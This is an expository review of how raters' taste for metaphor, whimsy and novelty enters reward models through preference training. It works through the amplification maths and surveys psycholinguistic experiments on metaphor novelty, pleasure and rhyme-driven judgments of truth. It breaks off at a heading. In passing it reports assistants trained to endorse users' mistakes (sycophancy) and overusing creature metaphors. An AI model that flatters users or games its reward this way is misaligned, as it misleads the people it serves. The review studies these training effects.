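# Rater preferences for figurative and novel language and their effect on reward models

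## How raters' taste in language enters a model's training

Companies that build chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude train them partly on judgments about which of two answers is better. People make some of these judgments and other language models make the rest. The judgments are meant to reflect accuracy and usefulness, but wording also influences them, so a model trained on many of them picks up the judges' taste in language. Some people suspect that judges are too fond of metaphor, whimsy and surprise, and that assistants therefore write with more flourish than their users want. Others think that judges favour text that sounds familiar, and that training on their choices makes assistants blander.

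Suppose someone asks why a laptop's fan gets so loud. One answer is, "The processor heats up when it works hard, and the fan spins faster to carry the heat away. Close programs you aren't using and clean the dust from the vents." Another gives the same advice but begins, "Your processor is a small dragon with too many errands, and the fan is its squire, flapping a towel." A rater who sees the pair once, in an afternoon of comparisons, might well pick the dragon version because it is livelier. Someone who asks a dozen such questions a day might enjoy the dragon once and then want plain answers. The preferences could also be reversed, with raters marking the metaphor down as silly and users wanting slightly livelier answers.

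### From a choice between answers to a habit of writing

A language model first learns to predict text, and at that stage it tends to continue a prompt rather than answer it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B gives George W. Bush's name and then continues with senators, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant, gives the name and the dates of his two terms and stops.

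Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant. Lambert divides it into three kinds of training: imitating good example answers, learning from preferences between answers, and practising on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems. Taste in language can have the most influence in the preference stage, which Lambert describes as "largely about style". A checker that only tests whether a sum is right gives the same reward to a plain solution and an ornate one.

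The classic form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It goes roughly like this:

1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. A rater picks the better one. The prompt, the two answers and the label together make a preference pair.
3. Engineers train a reward model on a large set of such pairs. This is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, and training pushes the number up for chosen answers and down for rejected ones.
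4. The assistant writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty holds the assistant near its starting point.

The label in step 2 doesn't record why the rater chose an answer. It is the same whether the rater chose the dragon for its charm or by a coin toss, so the reward model can learn only from regularities across many pairs. If chosen answers contain slightly more metaphors than rejected ones, the model can use metaphor to predict which answers raters will choose.

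Some developers train the assistant directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed how to do this while optimizing the same mathematical objective as training with a reward model. Raters' taste can still influence the assistant through the preference pairs.

The rater can also be an AI judge, a general language model that a developer prompts to score or compare texts. Developers can use its verdicts to label preference pairs or rank finished models. Lambert reprints an influential judging prompt from the chat evaluation MT-Bench. Its criteria include "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail", so the judge is supposed to weigh creativity whatever the user asked.

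### Figurative, novel and typical

Figurative language is wording that the writer does not mean literally. A metaphor describes one thing in terms of another, as when the processor is a dragon. A simile makes the comparison explicit with "like" or "as". Personification gives human traits to something that lacks them, such as the fan. Whimsy, a looser term, is a playful or fanciful tone. It often uses metaphor, but a made-up word can be whimsical without being a metaphor, and a metaphor for grief usually isn't whimsical.

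Readers don't notice most metaphors. In *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments*, Momen, Sitter and colleagues (2026) contrast the conventional metaphor in "to attack an argument", a sense that dictionaries list, with the unusual one in "the arrested water", from a novel by A. S. Byatt. They used a standard collection of English texts in which linguists had marked every metaphorical word, about 13% of the 186,673 words. Crowd workers had rated 15,155 of the marked words for novelty, and only 353 scored high enough to count as novel metaphors. Anyone who claims that raters "like metaphor" therefore needs to specify whether they mean conventional metaphors or the much smaller number that a reader would notice.

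Novelty and typicality are easy to confuse. Novelty is how unfamiliar an expression is to the reader, while typicality is how probable a text is under a language model, regardless of how a reader responds to it. Researchers usually measure typicality through surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to a word in its context, so high surprisal means low typicality.

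Surprisal measures novelty to a modest degree. Momen and colleagues compared the crowd's novelty ratings with surprisal from ten base models and found correlations between about 0.31 and 0.42, so even the best model left more than four fifths of the variation in the ratings unexplained. Within each model family, the larger models had weaker correlations on this natural text, but the trend reversed on sentences that researchers or GPT-4o had written for the purpose. In *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, Momen and Zarrieß (2026) then found that word frequency predicts the ratings better than surprisal does, with a correlation of 0.66. Early in training, surprisal from the smallest model they tested was nearly a measure of word frequency and came close to that figure, but its correlation with the ratings was 0.45 by the end. People seem to respond in large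 part to how rare a word is, and much less to how unexpected it is in context.

Improbable text can also simply be bad. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that making a model's word choices more random has little effect on how novel its text is judged to be, but a larger effect on how incoherent it is. A rater who rejects such text may be reacting to the incoherence rather than to any fresh imagery.

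Keeping the two properties apart removes some apparent conflicts in the evidence. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises a finding known as typicality bias: raters tend to favour answers to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the answers are equally correct. This is compatible with readers enjoying an unfamiliar image, and with raters enjoying figures of speech, since "light at the end of the tunnel" is figurative but highly typical and not novel to anyone. Typicality also depends on which model is used to measure it. The dragon may be improbable under a base model but quite probable under an assistant whose training has already made dragons more likely, and a new user may find it fresh when a long-standing user does not.

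### When a preference counts as a bias

Raters can have good reason to like metaphor. It can make an unfamiliar idea clear to a beginner, and a bedtime story without figures of speech would be a poor one. The preference becomes a bias when training rewards metaphor beyond its value to the person using the answer. Raters can also be biased against novelty, marking down fresh wording that would help users.

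Much of the research uses a different working standard. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measures the error of "preference models", its term for both reward models and AI judges, by their disagreement with a majority of human raters. This standard has the advantage of being measurable, but it treats the raters' taste as correct, so it cannot show when the raters themselves are wrong.

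Raters may sometimes favor an answer because its language is striking. They often did not ask the question and will not act on the answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists time pressure among the common failures of rating work, because hurried raters may fall back on superficial features. It adds that when two answers each have strengths and weaknesses, raters judge by whichever dimension happens to stand out. A vivid figure of speech may therefore sway the rating.

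Repetition is a harder problem because raters compare two answers to one prompt, and nothing in the comparison records how many similar metaphors a user has already seen that week. Each choice a rater makes could be reasonable, yet together they could still give the model an annoying habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), an account of creature metaphors that ChatGPT had come to overuse, grants that a single "little goblin" could be charming, but people minded the accumulation.

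A weakness of this definition is that researchers rarely measure an answer's value to its user directly. They rely instead on substitutes, such as the judgments of expert readers or of slower, more careful raters, and how far a result generalizes depends on the substitute.

### Three claims that can come apart

The suspicion that opened this section contains three claims, and any of them could be true without the others.

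- **People over-reward figurative, whimsical or novel language.** Testing this requires comparing what human raters choose with what serves the people who use the answers.
- **AI judges over-reward it.** A judge could have learned this from human labels. It could also owe the taste to its own training text, or to a prompt that asks for creativity, in which case human raters might show no such leaning.
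- **Reward models enlarge a small human taste.** Here people lean only slightly towards the feature, and the reward model gives it more weight than their choices justify.

The remedies also differ, because better instructions for human raters would not change an AI judge's own preferences. The claim about reward models is separate from a later effect, which arises when the assistant is trained against the reward. Even if the reward model reproduces a small preference perfectly, this training can greatly amplify it, by an amount that can be calculated mathematically.

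### How a small leaning becomes a large habit

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Only the difference between the scores matters, since adding the same constant to both changes nothing. During training, each pair contributes a loss of −log P(chosen over rejected), which shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected one's. Turned round, the formula gives the score difference that a given preference rate implies:

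r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

If raters pick the figurative version 55% of the time, all else equal, the reward bonus for being figurative is ln(55/45), or about 0.20.

The next stage trains the assistant to earn a high reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is a coefficient β multiplied by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. As Rafailov and colleagues set out, this problem has an exact solution. For each possible answer,

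new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and a constant that is the same for every answer to a given prompt makes the probabilities add up to one. When two answers differ only in the bonus, the constant and everything else cancel, and the odds of the figurative one grow by a factor of exp(bonus/β). With a bonus of 0.20 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 7.4, which is roughly the raters' odds of 55 to 45 raised to the tenth power.

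If the starting model used such a figure of speech in 10% of its answers, the odds would be 1 to 9, or 0.11. Multiplying those odds by 7.4 gives 0.82, which corresponds to about 45% of answers. A preference that a casual observer of the raters would barely notice would therefore make the figure of speech more than four times as common.

How much the habit grows depends heavily on both numbers. The table shows the share of answers with the feature after training, starting from 10% in each case.

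| Raters pick the feature | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% of the time | 10% | 12% | 14% | 20% |
| 53% | 11% | 17% | 27% | 55% |
| 55% | 12% | 23% | 45% | 86% |
| 60% | 14% | 46% | 86% | over 99% |

The same table also applies to the rival view. If raters pick the more familiar wording 55% of the time, the reward model gives familiar wording the bonus, and training makes novel wording less common.

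A stylistic preference can affect the reward model even if only some raters share it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) run this calculation in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* to examine the concern that stress alters what raters reward. In one of their illustrations, a fifth of the judgments shift by 15 percentage points and the rest don't change, which moves the overall rate from 50% to 53% and the reward difference by about 0.12. A stylistic preference of that strength in one rater out of five would have the same effect. Collecting more labels from the same pool would not remove it, because only random disagreement averages out as the data grow.

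The reward model's learned bonus of 0.20 accurately reflects a 55% preference. The model would be exaggerating the preference if it had learned a larger bonus, but this is harder to detect than it looks. A reward model that had learned exactly 0.20 would score the figurative version higher in every well-matched pair, because its scores don't vary from one rating to the next as people's choices do. A majority of three raters, each with a 55% chance of choosing the figurative version, would favour it in only about 57% of pairs. The model would therefore disagree with the human majority in about 43% of pairs even though it hadn't exaggerated the preference.

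Bharadwaj and colleagues studied five features of style (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness), but not metaphor. In data used to train several reward models, human raters had picked the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other answer had none. This is close to the 55% in the worked example, although the answers also differed in other ways. On pairs that the researchers built to differ mainly in one feature, the average correlation between having the feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. The steadiness of a model's scores could partly explain the difference in size, but not the opposite signs if the model had faithfully learned the taste of those same people. However, its training labels came from other raters, who judged pairs that had not been matched in this way, so some of the disagreement may be between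 two groups of people.

The worked example assumes that the model reaches the exact optimum, but developers may stop training before it does. It also treats β = 0.1 as meaningful without the scale of the rewards. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that multiplying every reward by a number has the same effect as dividing β by that number, so β alone indicates little about the pressure on the model.

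The example also gives the figurative version the same bonus in every context, which is probably its least realistic assumption. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analysed training without that assumption, for assistants that agree with users' mistakes. (Their β is the inverse of the one here.) When training pressure is weak, a behaviour becomes more common if answers that show it have a higher average reward, which depends on how strongly raters feel as well as how often they agree. Suppose raters choose the figurative version 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and only 10% of the time in the tenth, where the user has asked about a biopsy result. They still choose it slightly more than half the time overall, but the average bonus is about −0.04, so weak training would make figures of speech a little rarer. Under strong pressure the highest scores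 count for more, so a few figurative answers with exceptional rewards can make figures of speech more common even if the typical figurative answer scores below its plain counterpart.

Shapira and colleagues also tested the direction of the effect. For each question that included a user's mistaken belief, they had a model write 64 answers endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it, then scored them all with public reward models. The endorsing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, agreement with the mistake rose on the questions where endorsing answers had scored higher and fell on the others, as the mechanism predicts. The size of the effect of raters' taste in real training is much less certain, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say the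 effect in their own version of the mechanism remains to be measured.

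## Experiments on how much novelty readers enjoy in figurative language

Preference training can magnify a slight preference among raters for or against fresh wording. Psychologists and literary scholars were studying readers' taste for unfamiliar wording long before chat assistants existed. They usually ask people to rate short phrases, sentences or poems for pleasure or beauty on a seven-point scale. In these experiments, readers seldom rated the strangest wording highest, but in several they preferred moderately unfamiliar wording to familiar wording.

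### What the theories predict

In *Weapons of Mass Distraction*, Giora, Fein and colleagues (2004) compare familiar phrases, such as "a piece of paper", with two kinds of new phrase. Some, such as "a peace of paper", which could describe a worthless treaty, bring the familiar phrase to mind. Others, such as "a pill of pepper", bring no particular phrase to mind. Theories of aesthetic pleasure differ on which kind people should like best.

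The psychologist Daniel Berlyne argued in 1971 that novelty arouses people, and that pleasure follows an inverted U, rising with arousal up to a moderately high point and then falling. By this account, readers should enjoy "a peace of paper" most, feel little about "a piece of paper" and dislike "a pill of pepper". Repeated exposure makes a phrase less novel, so a reader's response to it can change over time.

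Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman argued in 2004 that people enjoy whatever they can process easily. In reading, processing fluency is how easily someone takes in and understands a text. By this theory, readers should prefer a familiar phrase such as "a piece of paper". The theory is also one explanation for typicality bias, since predictable text is usually easier to read. In *Stimulus Complexity Can Enhance Art Appreciation*, Husselman, Filho and colleagues (2024) cite experiments in which easily perceived images led to more activity in the muscles used for smiling.

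The Russian critic Viktor Shklovsky had taken nearly the opposite view in 1917. He thought art should make familiar things strange, a technique English-speaking critics call defamiliarization, because difficulty slows perception and makes people notice what they overlook out of habit. Read strictly, this implies that readers will prefer the wording that departs furthest from the ordinary.

Giora and her colleagues consider their optimal innovation hypothesis closest to Shklovsky's theory, but they set a limit on strangeness. A phrase is optimally innovative if it produces a new response that differs in kind from the familiar one, but still brings the familiar response to mind automatically and lets the reader compare the two. "A peace of paper" qualifies. "A single piece of paper" doesn't, because it adds no new meaning, and "a pill of pepper" doesn't, because it recalls no familiar phrase.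 Unlike Berlyne, they expect people to like very familiar phrases fairly well. They also deny that figurative language has any special appeal, and their definition includes literal puns such as "Sofa So Good", the name of a London furniture shop.

Graf and Landwehr's pleasure-interest model divides liking into two stages. As Husselman and colleagues describe it, people first react automatically and like what is easy. If they find something difficult and are motivated to continue, they think about it deliberately. They become interested if they resolve the difficulty, and confused or bored if they can't. A reader can therefore end up liking a hard phrase more than an easy one, but only if they want to work on it and succeed.

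Husselman and colleagues support this model with evidence from pictures. In an earlier experiment with abstract art, viewers rated complex works as more beautiful than simple ones only when they could find meaning in the works fairly easily. In the team's own experiments, people's liking for graffiti rose steadily with how interesting earlier viewers had found each image. This second result is weaker evidence, since people may like interesting pictures for reasons unrelated to mastering a difficulty.

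### Puns and reinterpreted idioms

Giora and colleagues ran six experiments with Hebrew speakers. For the first, they wrote three altered versions of each of 30 familiar expressions. In a pretest, 95% of readers said the versions called optimal innovations differed in meaning from the originals, and 23% said so of the slight variants. Eighty students then rated the phrases for familiarity and pleasure, and each student saw only one version of any expression.

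| Version | Example | Familiarity (1–7) | Pleasure (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar expression | Body and soul | 6.79 | 3.79 |
| Slight variant | Bodies and souls | 5.52 | 3.42 |
| Optimal innovation | Body and sole | 4.04 | 5.31 |
| Pure innovation | Bobby and Saul | 2.02 | 2.56 |

The optimal innovations scored about a point and a half above the familiar expressions, a large gap on a seven-point scale. The rest of the pattern fits Berlyne's curve less well. A slight variant is closer to the curve's peak than the original, so people should like it more, but the students rated it a little lower.

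The researchers next tested whether optimal innovations bring the original phrases to mind. Forty employees of high-tech companies read an altered phrase and then the familiar one. They took 1.12 seconds to read the familiar phrase after an optimal innovation and 1.21 seconds after a pure innovation, which suggests that the optimal innovation had already brought it to mind.

"Body and sole" and "body and soul" differ in wording as well as novelty, so the third experiment kept the words the same. Forty students read questions such as "You don't know your right from left?" In one version, the question introduced an advertisement for a general reference work, and the idiom kept its usual meaning. In the other, it introduced an advertisement for a guide to Israel's political factions, which forced readers to reinterpret "right" and "left". The average pleasure rating was 3.47 with the usual meaning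 and 4.74 with the new one.

The fourth experiment tests the fluency theory most directly because it measured both reading time and pleasure. Thirty graduate students read the advertisement for the political guide after one of three openings. After a straightforward opening about wanting to understand the political situation, they read it in 2.51 seconds and rated the whole text 2.77. After the idiom, they took 2.89 seconds but rated the text 4.09. After an irrelevant opening about people who sing in the shower, they took 3.11 seconds and rated the text only 1.57. Readers preferred a text that took longer to read when the extra effort helped them find a relevant meaning. The pleasure-interest model would predict this result, which is hard to explain if only ease matters.

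The fifth experiment introduced metaphor. Sixty students, of whom 54 completed the task, read short stories that ended in a phrase with either a figurative or a literal meaning. In one story, a tired woman hates looking in the mirror in the morning and seeing "a geometrical abstract painting". In the literal version, the phrase refers to a painting that her living room still lacks. The students gave novel metaphors an average rating of 4.02 and the same phrases in their literal sense 3.53. The metaphors were extremely unfamiliar, with familiarity scores below 2, but the stories gave readers enough context to understand them.

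The researchers also expected readers to enjoy very familiar metaphors less than the same words taken literally, because the literal reading would be more surprising. One example was "big eyes", meaning ordering more food than one can eat. The literal versions scored slightly higher, at 3.78 against 3.64, but the difference was not statistically significant. It was significant, at 4.02 against 3.60, only after the researchers selected the ten most familiar of the 20 metaphors. Selecting a subset after the full set shows no significant difference makes a chance result more likely. The published test statistics for this comparison are also identical to those for the ten most novel metaphors, so one set may be a copying error. The experiment is therefore better evidence that readers enjoy novel metaphors in a helpful context than that figurativeness itself makes no difference.

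In the last experiment, thirty students rated how pleasurable they found drawings. Familiar images, such as the dove of peace, averaged 3.23. Altered versions, such as a dove whose wing is a hand offering a handshake, averaged 3.76, and versions in which the original was hard to recognise averaged 2.68. The order is the same as for the phrases, but the optimal innovations have a much smaller advantage.

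### Changing a metaphor or extending it

In 2017 Giora and three colleagues restated the hypothesis in terms of "default" responses, the interpretations that a phrase normally brings to mind. Under this version, a phrase is optimally innovative if it prompts a nondefault response while the default one remains available for comparison. Giora (2018) describes aesthetic pleasure as partly a by-product of the default response's involvement in the nondefault one. The default can be figurative, as when someone hears "I run for office" and normally thinks of an election, not of running.

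In *Difficulty and pleasure in the comprehension of verb-based metaphor sentences*, Errington, Thye and Mirman (2022) point out that most of Giora's examples of optimal innovation are puns, which introduce a new subject. A poet who refreshes a stock metaphor by writing that a new dawn "blooms" instead of "breaks" is still talking about the future, and it isn't obvious that this change is large enough to count as optimal innovation.

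The researchers wrote variations on 62 familiar metaphors. Some had a new verb and others kept the verb but extended the image, with a moderate and an excessive form of each kind. After a first round of ratings, they kept the 45 sets that best suited the design. Sixty English speakers then each rated 75 sentences for ease and pleasure. The table shows the difference between the average ratings for each variation and those for the familiar metaphor, in this case "I grasp the meaning".

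| Variation | Example | Ease | Pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate change of verb | I brush the meaning | −1.32 | −0.27 |
| Excessive change of verb | I tickle the meaning | −2.14 | −0.75 |
| Moderate extension | I grasp the meaning and shake it vigorously | −0.89 | +0.40 |
| Excessive extension | I grasp the meaning and swing on it | −2.03 | −0.37 |

Only the moderate extensions beat the familiar metaphors. With changed verbs, pleasure simply fell as the sentences became harder, as the fluency theory predicts. (The drop in pleasure for excessive extensions narrowly missed statistical significance.)

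Within every kind of sentence, readers preferred the examples they found easier, and this preference was somewhat stronger for the novel versions than for the familiar metaphors. At an average level of ease, the moderately changed verbs were almost exactly as pleasant as the familiar metaphors, so their disadvantage seems to come from being harder to understand. The moderate extensions kept an advantage of about half a point. Ease and novelty can therefore both add to pleasure, and a writer does best with an image that is new but still easy to follow.

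Errington and colleagues suggest that timing explains why extensions did better. In "I grasp the meaning and shake it vigorously", readers have already understood the stock metaphor when the new part arrives. In "I brush the meaning", a single early word has to convey both the familiar idea and the departure from it. Length may also be a reason, since the extended sentences had 9 to 14 words and the others 4 to 6, and the experiment didn't test extensions that added no new image. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because the excessive extensions were just as long and readers liked them less than the short originals.

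The study also illustrates why typicality is a poor guide to this kind of pleasure. Google's database of phrase frequencies lacked 47 of the 62 moderately changed verb phrases and 52 of the 62 excessively changed ones. Both groups were about equally rare by that measure, but readers clearly preferred the moderate changes.

People who scored higher on a test of recognising what words have in common found the metaphors easier but enjoyed them less. Those one standard deviation above the average score rated the familiar metaphors about a third of a point lower for pleasure, while ratings for the extensions hardly varied with the score. The pattern for changed verbs doesn't fit the plausible explanation that skilled readers enjoy difficult metaphors more and easy ones less.

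In *Effects of ease of comprehension and individual differences on the pleasure experienced*, Errington, Thye and colleagues (2024) repeated the study with 89 students and again found a gain only for moderate extensions. When they combined the two samples, verbal skill now had little relation to pleasure. People who were more open to new experiences found the metaphors easier, especially the familiar ones, but didn't enjoy them noticeably more. People who spent more time on creative hobbies gave the moderate extensions higher pleasure ratings. Most of the other associations were very small, so the contrast between verbs and extensions is better supported than any of the differences between readers.

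### Beautiful metaphors and apt ones

Aptness is how well a metaphor's image fits what it describes, and a metaphor can be pleasing without being very apt. In *Aptness and beauty in metaphor*, McQuire, McCollum and Chatterjee (2016) tested whether people find apt metaphors beautiful. They used 296 novel metaphors of the form "The X is a Y". The participants were young adults, published writers with a degree in creative writing, and older adults with an average age of about 65. In each group, 20 people rated the metaphors for aptness and another 20 rated them for beauty.

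The two sets of ratings were correlated only among the older adults, and only modestly (0.30). The writers rated "The rejection letter was a slap" the most apt metaphor and "The love letters were fading footsteps" the most beautiful. The young adults rated "The coffee was a caffeine bullet" the most apt and "His children were his heartbeat" the most beautiful.

Familiarity explains part of the difference. All the sentences were new to the raters, but some expressed ideas that felt familiar, and every group found those more apt (correlations of 0.61 to 0.74). The correlation between familiarity and beauty was 0.15 among older adults, absent among young adults and −0.23 among the writers. Older adults mostly found a metaphor beautiful if it was about something pleasant (a correlation of 0.78). This tendency was weaker among young adults and absent among the writers.

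The young adults and the writers also gave higher beauty ratings to the metaphors that seemed more figurative, with a correlation of about 0.29 in both groups. This is some of the more direct evidence that people can like figurativeness for its own sake. However, familiarity and figurativeness together explained only about 9% of the variation in the writers' beauty ratings, so those ratings depended mostly on other things.

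How easily people could interpret a metaphor did not correlate significantly with its beauty in any of the groups. This counts against a simple fluency theory, but ease of interpretation was measured as the share of plausible interpretations that other readers had written, which may not capture how easy the sentence felt.

### Proverbs and verse

*Old Proverbs in New Skins* (Bohrn, Altmann and colleagues, 2012) used German proverbs to test the fluency theory, defamiliarization and the optimal innovation hypothesis against each other. The researchers changed one word in each of a set of familiar proverbs, such as "Time is money." Some changes kept the meaning ("Time means money") and others altered it ("Time eats money"). They also included unfamiliar proverbs and sentences without rhetorical features. Twenty-six people read all 200 items in a brain scanner and afterwards rated their beauty.

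Familiar proverbs scored highest, averaging 4.84, as the fluency theory predicts. The optimal innovation hypothesis predicts that phrases like "Time eats money" should score highest, but they averaged only 3.69. Neither theory fully explains the other results. Unfamiliar proverbs came second, at 4.03, although they were harder to process than the plain sentences, which averaged 3.66. Proverbs with a synonym swapped in scored lowest, at 3.35, and the scans suggested that people may have processed them as mistakes.

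Part of the conflict with Giora's results may come from the materials. Proverbs state accepted wisdom, and the instructions let people consider whether they approved of the message. "Time eats money" casts doubt on the original message, so a reader could find it clever and still not call it beautiful. The altered proverbs may also have been poor examples of optimal innovation, since another group of readers had rated them no more inventive than the originals. The brain scans showed more activity in regions associated with emotion for "Time eats money" than for "Time means money". This suggests that people reacted more strongly to a change of meaning, though not necessarily favourably.

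Poets often combine unusual wording with regular patterns. In *Parallelisms and deviations*, Menninghaus, Wagner and colleagues (2024) examined both in German poems, humorous couplets and proverbs. They define parallelisms as repeated patterns, such as rhyme, metre and alliteration, that help a reader anticipate what is coming, and deviations as departures from normal word forms or word order. They took 32 poems, 32 couplets and 32 proverbs and wrote versions without rhyme, without metre and without either. They collected more than 25,000 sets of ratings from 282 readers.

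When the researchers analysed parallelism and deviation together, an increase of one standard deviation in parallelism was associated with a 0.52-point rise in beauty and liking, and the same increase in deviation with a 0.38-point fall. Deviation also made texts less comprehensible and, contrary to the researchers' prediction from the pleasure-interest model, less interesting. For several ratings, adding parallelism helped less as texts became more patterned.

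The result for deviation is less certain than it appears from these figures. Poets often bend word order to make a rhyme or keep the metre, so removing rhyme and metre usually removed deviations as well. Deviation had a positive effect on some ratings when the researchers analysed it alone, but the effect was no longer significant once they accounted for rhyme and metre. The original texts still earned the highest ratings despite their odd wording, so readers evidently accept some deviation when it comes with strong patterns such as rhyme and metre. The study didn't measure metaphor or simile, so its results may not apply to them.

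### From single sentences to an assistant's answers

The researchers asked whether people enjoyed a phrase and sometimes whether they understood it, but not whether it helped them understand anything else. Errington and colleagues asked readers to consider how "effective, satisfying, or powerful" a sentence was and suggested imagining it in a book or poem. Someone who wants to quieten a laptop has a different purpose, and the dragon in the earlier example might get a high pleasure rating and still make the advice harder to follow. Of the qualities in these studies, aptness is probably the closest to what makes a metaphor useful in an explanation. Two of McQuire's three populations showed no relation between aptness and beauty, so a rater who picks the more beautiful image won't necessarily pick the more helpful one.

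The effect sizes won't carry over directly to comparisons between answers either. Readers saw "body and sole" on its own and could judge only its wording, whereas a rater comparing two answers also sees differences in accuracy, length and organisation. A reward model learns from raters' choices, and a half-point gain in average pleasure doesn't show how often people would choose one answer over another.

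The results are more useful for predicting which figures of speech raters might favour. If the pleasure-interest model is right, a rater in a hurry may judge a difficult metaphor on first impression and never reach the stage at which it becomes interesting. The same rater could still enjoy a light image that extends a stock phrase, such as a laptop that is "running hot and panting to keep up". Hurried rating would then favour easy, playful metaphors over demanding ones. This fits both the suspicion that raters like whimsy and the rival view that they like the familiar, but none of these studies tested it on assistants' answers.

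Raters' beliefs about who wrote a text could also affect how they judge its figurative language. Errington and colleagues cite earlier research in which people found odd metaphors more meaningful, and spent longer trying to make sense of them, when they thought a poet rather than a computer program had written them. People who rate a chat assistant usually know a program wrote the answer, so they may be less patient with its stranger images than readers are with poems. None of this evidence concerns AI judges, which may not rate nonsensical phrases as low as human readers do.

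The choice of raters could reverse the preference a reward model learns. If developers collected beauty ratings of the 296 metaphors that McQuire and colleagues used, a model trained on the older adults' ratings would learn to favour familiar ideas slightly, while one trained on the published writers' ratings would learn to favour unfamiliar ones.

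## Experiments on figurative wording, perceived truth and repeated exposure

Developers typically ask raters which answer is more accurate or helpful, rather than which one they enjoyed more, and a careful rater might be able to set enjoyment aside. Psychologists have tested whether people can do this by changing the form of a statement and then asking about its content. Other experiments track how people's reactions change with repeated exposure to the same thing, which regular users of an assistant also experience.

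### Rhyme and perceived accuracy

In *The Keats heuristic*, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) tested whether people treat rhyme as a sign of truth. They took 30 little-known rhyming sayings, such as "Woes unite foes", and made two non-rhyming versions of each by replacing a word with a synonym ("Misfortunes unite foes" and "Woes unite enemies"). In a pilot, all 20 students agreed that the versions in each set meant the same thing. Sixty other American students then saw one version of each saying and rated it on nine-point scales.

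The students rated how accurately each saying described human behaviour, giving the rhyming versions an average of 6.38 and the two altered versions 5.15 and 5.33. They found all three versions about equally easy to understand. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether rhyming sayings describe people more accurately than others, and all 60 students said no. Asking raters to explain their choices might therefore not reveal this kind of influence.

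Some of the altered sayings were clumsy, such as "Great spenders are bad loaners", so the students may have rated them lower for that reason. In *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), the same researchers checked this by also changing words in sayings that had never rhymed, such as "Fools live poor to die rich", which became "Fools live poor to die wealthy". Tonković and Marković (2025) report in *Bez alata nema posla. Efekt rime u izrekama* that accuracy ratings fell only when the change removed a rhyme. In the 2000 study, the advantage of rhyme also shrank when the researchers cautioned people to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its meaning.

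Tonković and Marković repeated the second experiment in Croatian with 153 people aged 18 to 25 and found a much smaller effect. On a seven-point scale, rhyming sayings averaged 5.28 and the same sayings without the rhyme averaged 5.04. They concluded that a warning to focus on meaning did not remove the effect, but the gap was only 0.09 points in the group that received the warning, compared with 0.24 in the other group. That difference between the groups could have been due to chance, so the study doesn't settle whether such warnings work.

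Repeating words in reverse order had an even smaller effect. Kara-Yakoubian, Walker and colleagues (2020), in *Beauty and truth, truth and beauty*, studied sentences such as "Success is getting what you want. Happiness is wanting what you get." In three of four studies, with 797 participants in all, people judged these more accurate than paraphrases without the reversal. The largest difference was 6.28 against 6.08, less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

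These results show that form can influence judgments of truth, but rhyme and reversal are regular patterns, not metaphors or unfamiliar images. Rhyme and reversal may work by making a sentence easier to process. Familiarity can have a similar effect. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh cite earlier research in which students judged "Opposites attract" more accurate than unfamiliar statements of the same claim. A rater who relied on familiarity would tend to favour a familiar saying over a new one, as the rival view predicts.

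### Sentences that only sound deep

Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, tested sentences with no intended meaning. They took ten from websites that randomly combine vague buzzwords into grammatical sentences, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". They asked 279 Canadian students to think about what each sentence might mean and rate how profound it was from 1 to 5. The average rating was 2.6, between "somewhat profound" and "fairly profound", and 27% of the students gave the sentences an average rating above 3.

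In a later study, 114 online workers also rated ordinary statements and motivational quotations. Ordinary statements such as "Newborn babies require constant attention" averaged 1.44, and quotations such as "A wet person does not fear the rain" averaged 3.05. The pseudo-profound set, which now combined the random sentences with vague posts by the wellness author Deepak Chopra, averaged 2.72. The workers rated figurative language with a recognisable meaning somewhat above empty language, and both far above plain statements.

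The question partly explains that gap, since a statement about newborn babies can be true and useful without being profound. The researchers didn't ask which sentence was more informative, and the scale didn't let participants mark a sentence as meaningless. The results are a reason to be careful with rating instructions that ask for depth or insight, but they don't show that people would choose empty sentences when looking for help.

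In the first study, students who did better on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer rated the random sentences lower (a correlation of −0.33). Pennycook and colleagues suggest that such people are more likely to blame the sentence when they can't find a meaning, while others may mistake vagueness for depth.

Giora's readers, by contrast, gave "Bobby and Saul" the lowest pleasure rating of any version. That phrase also lacks an obvious point, but it contains no words like "wholeness" or "infinite" to suggest one. Readers may tolerate strange wording better when its vocabulary sounds important, but the results could also differ because the two experiments asked different questions.

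### Metaphor in persuasive messages

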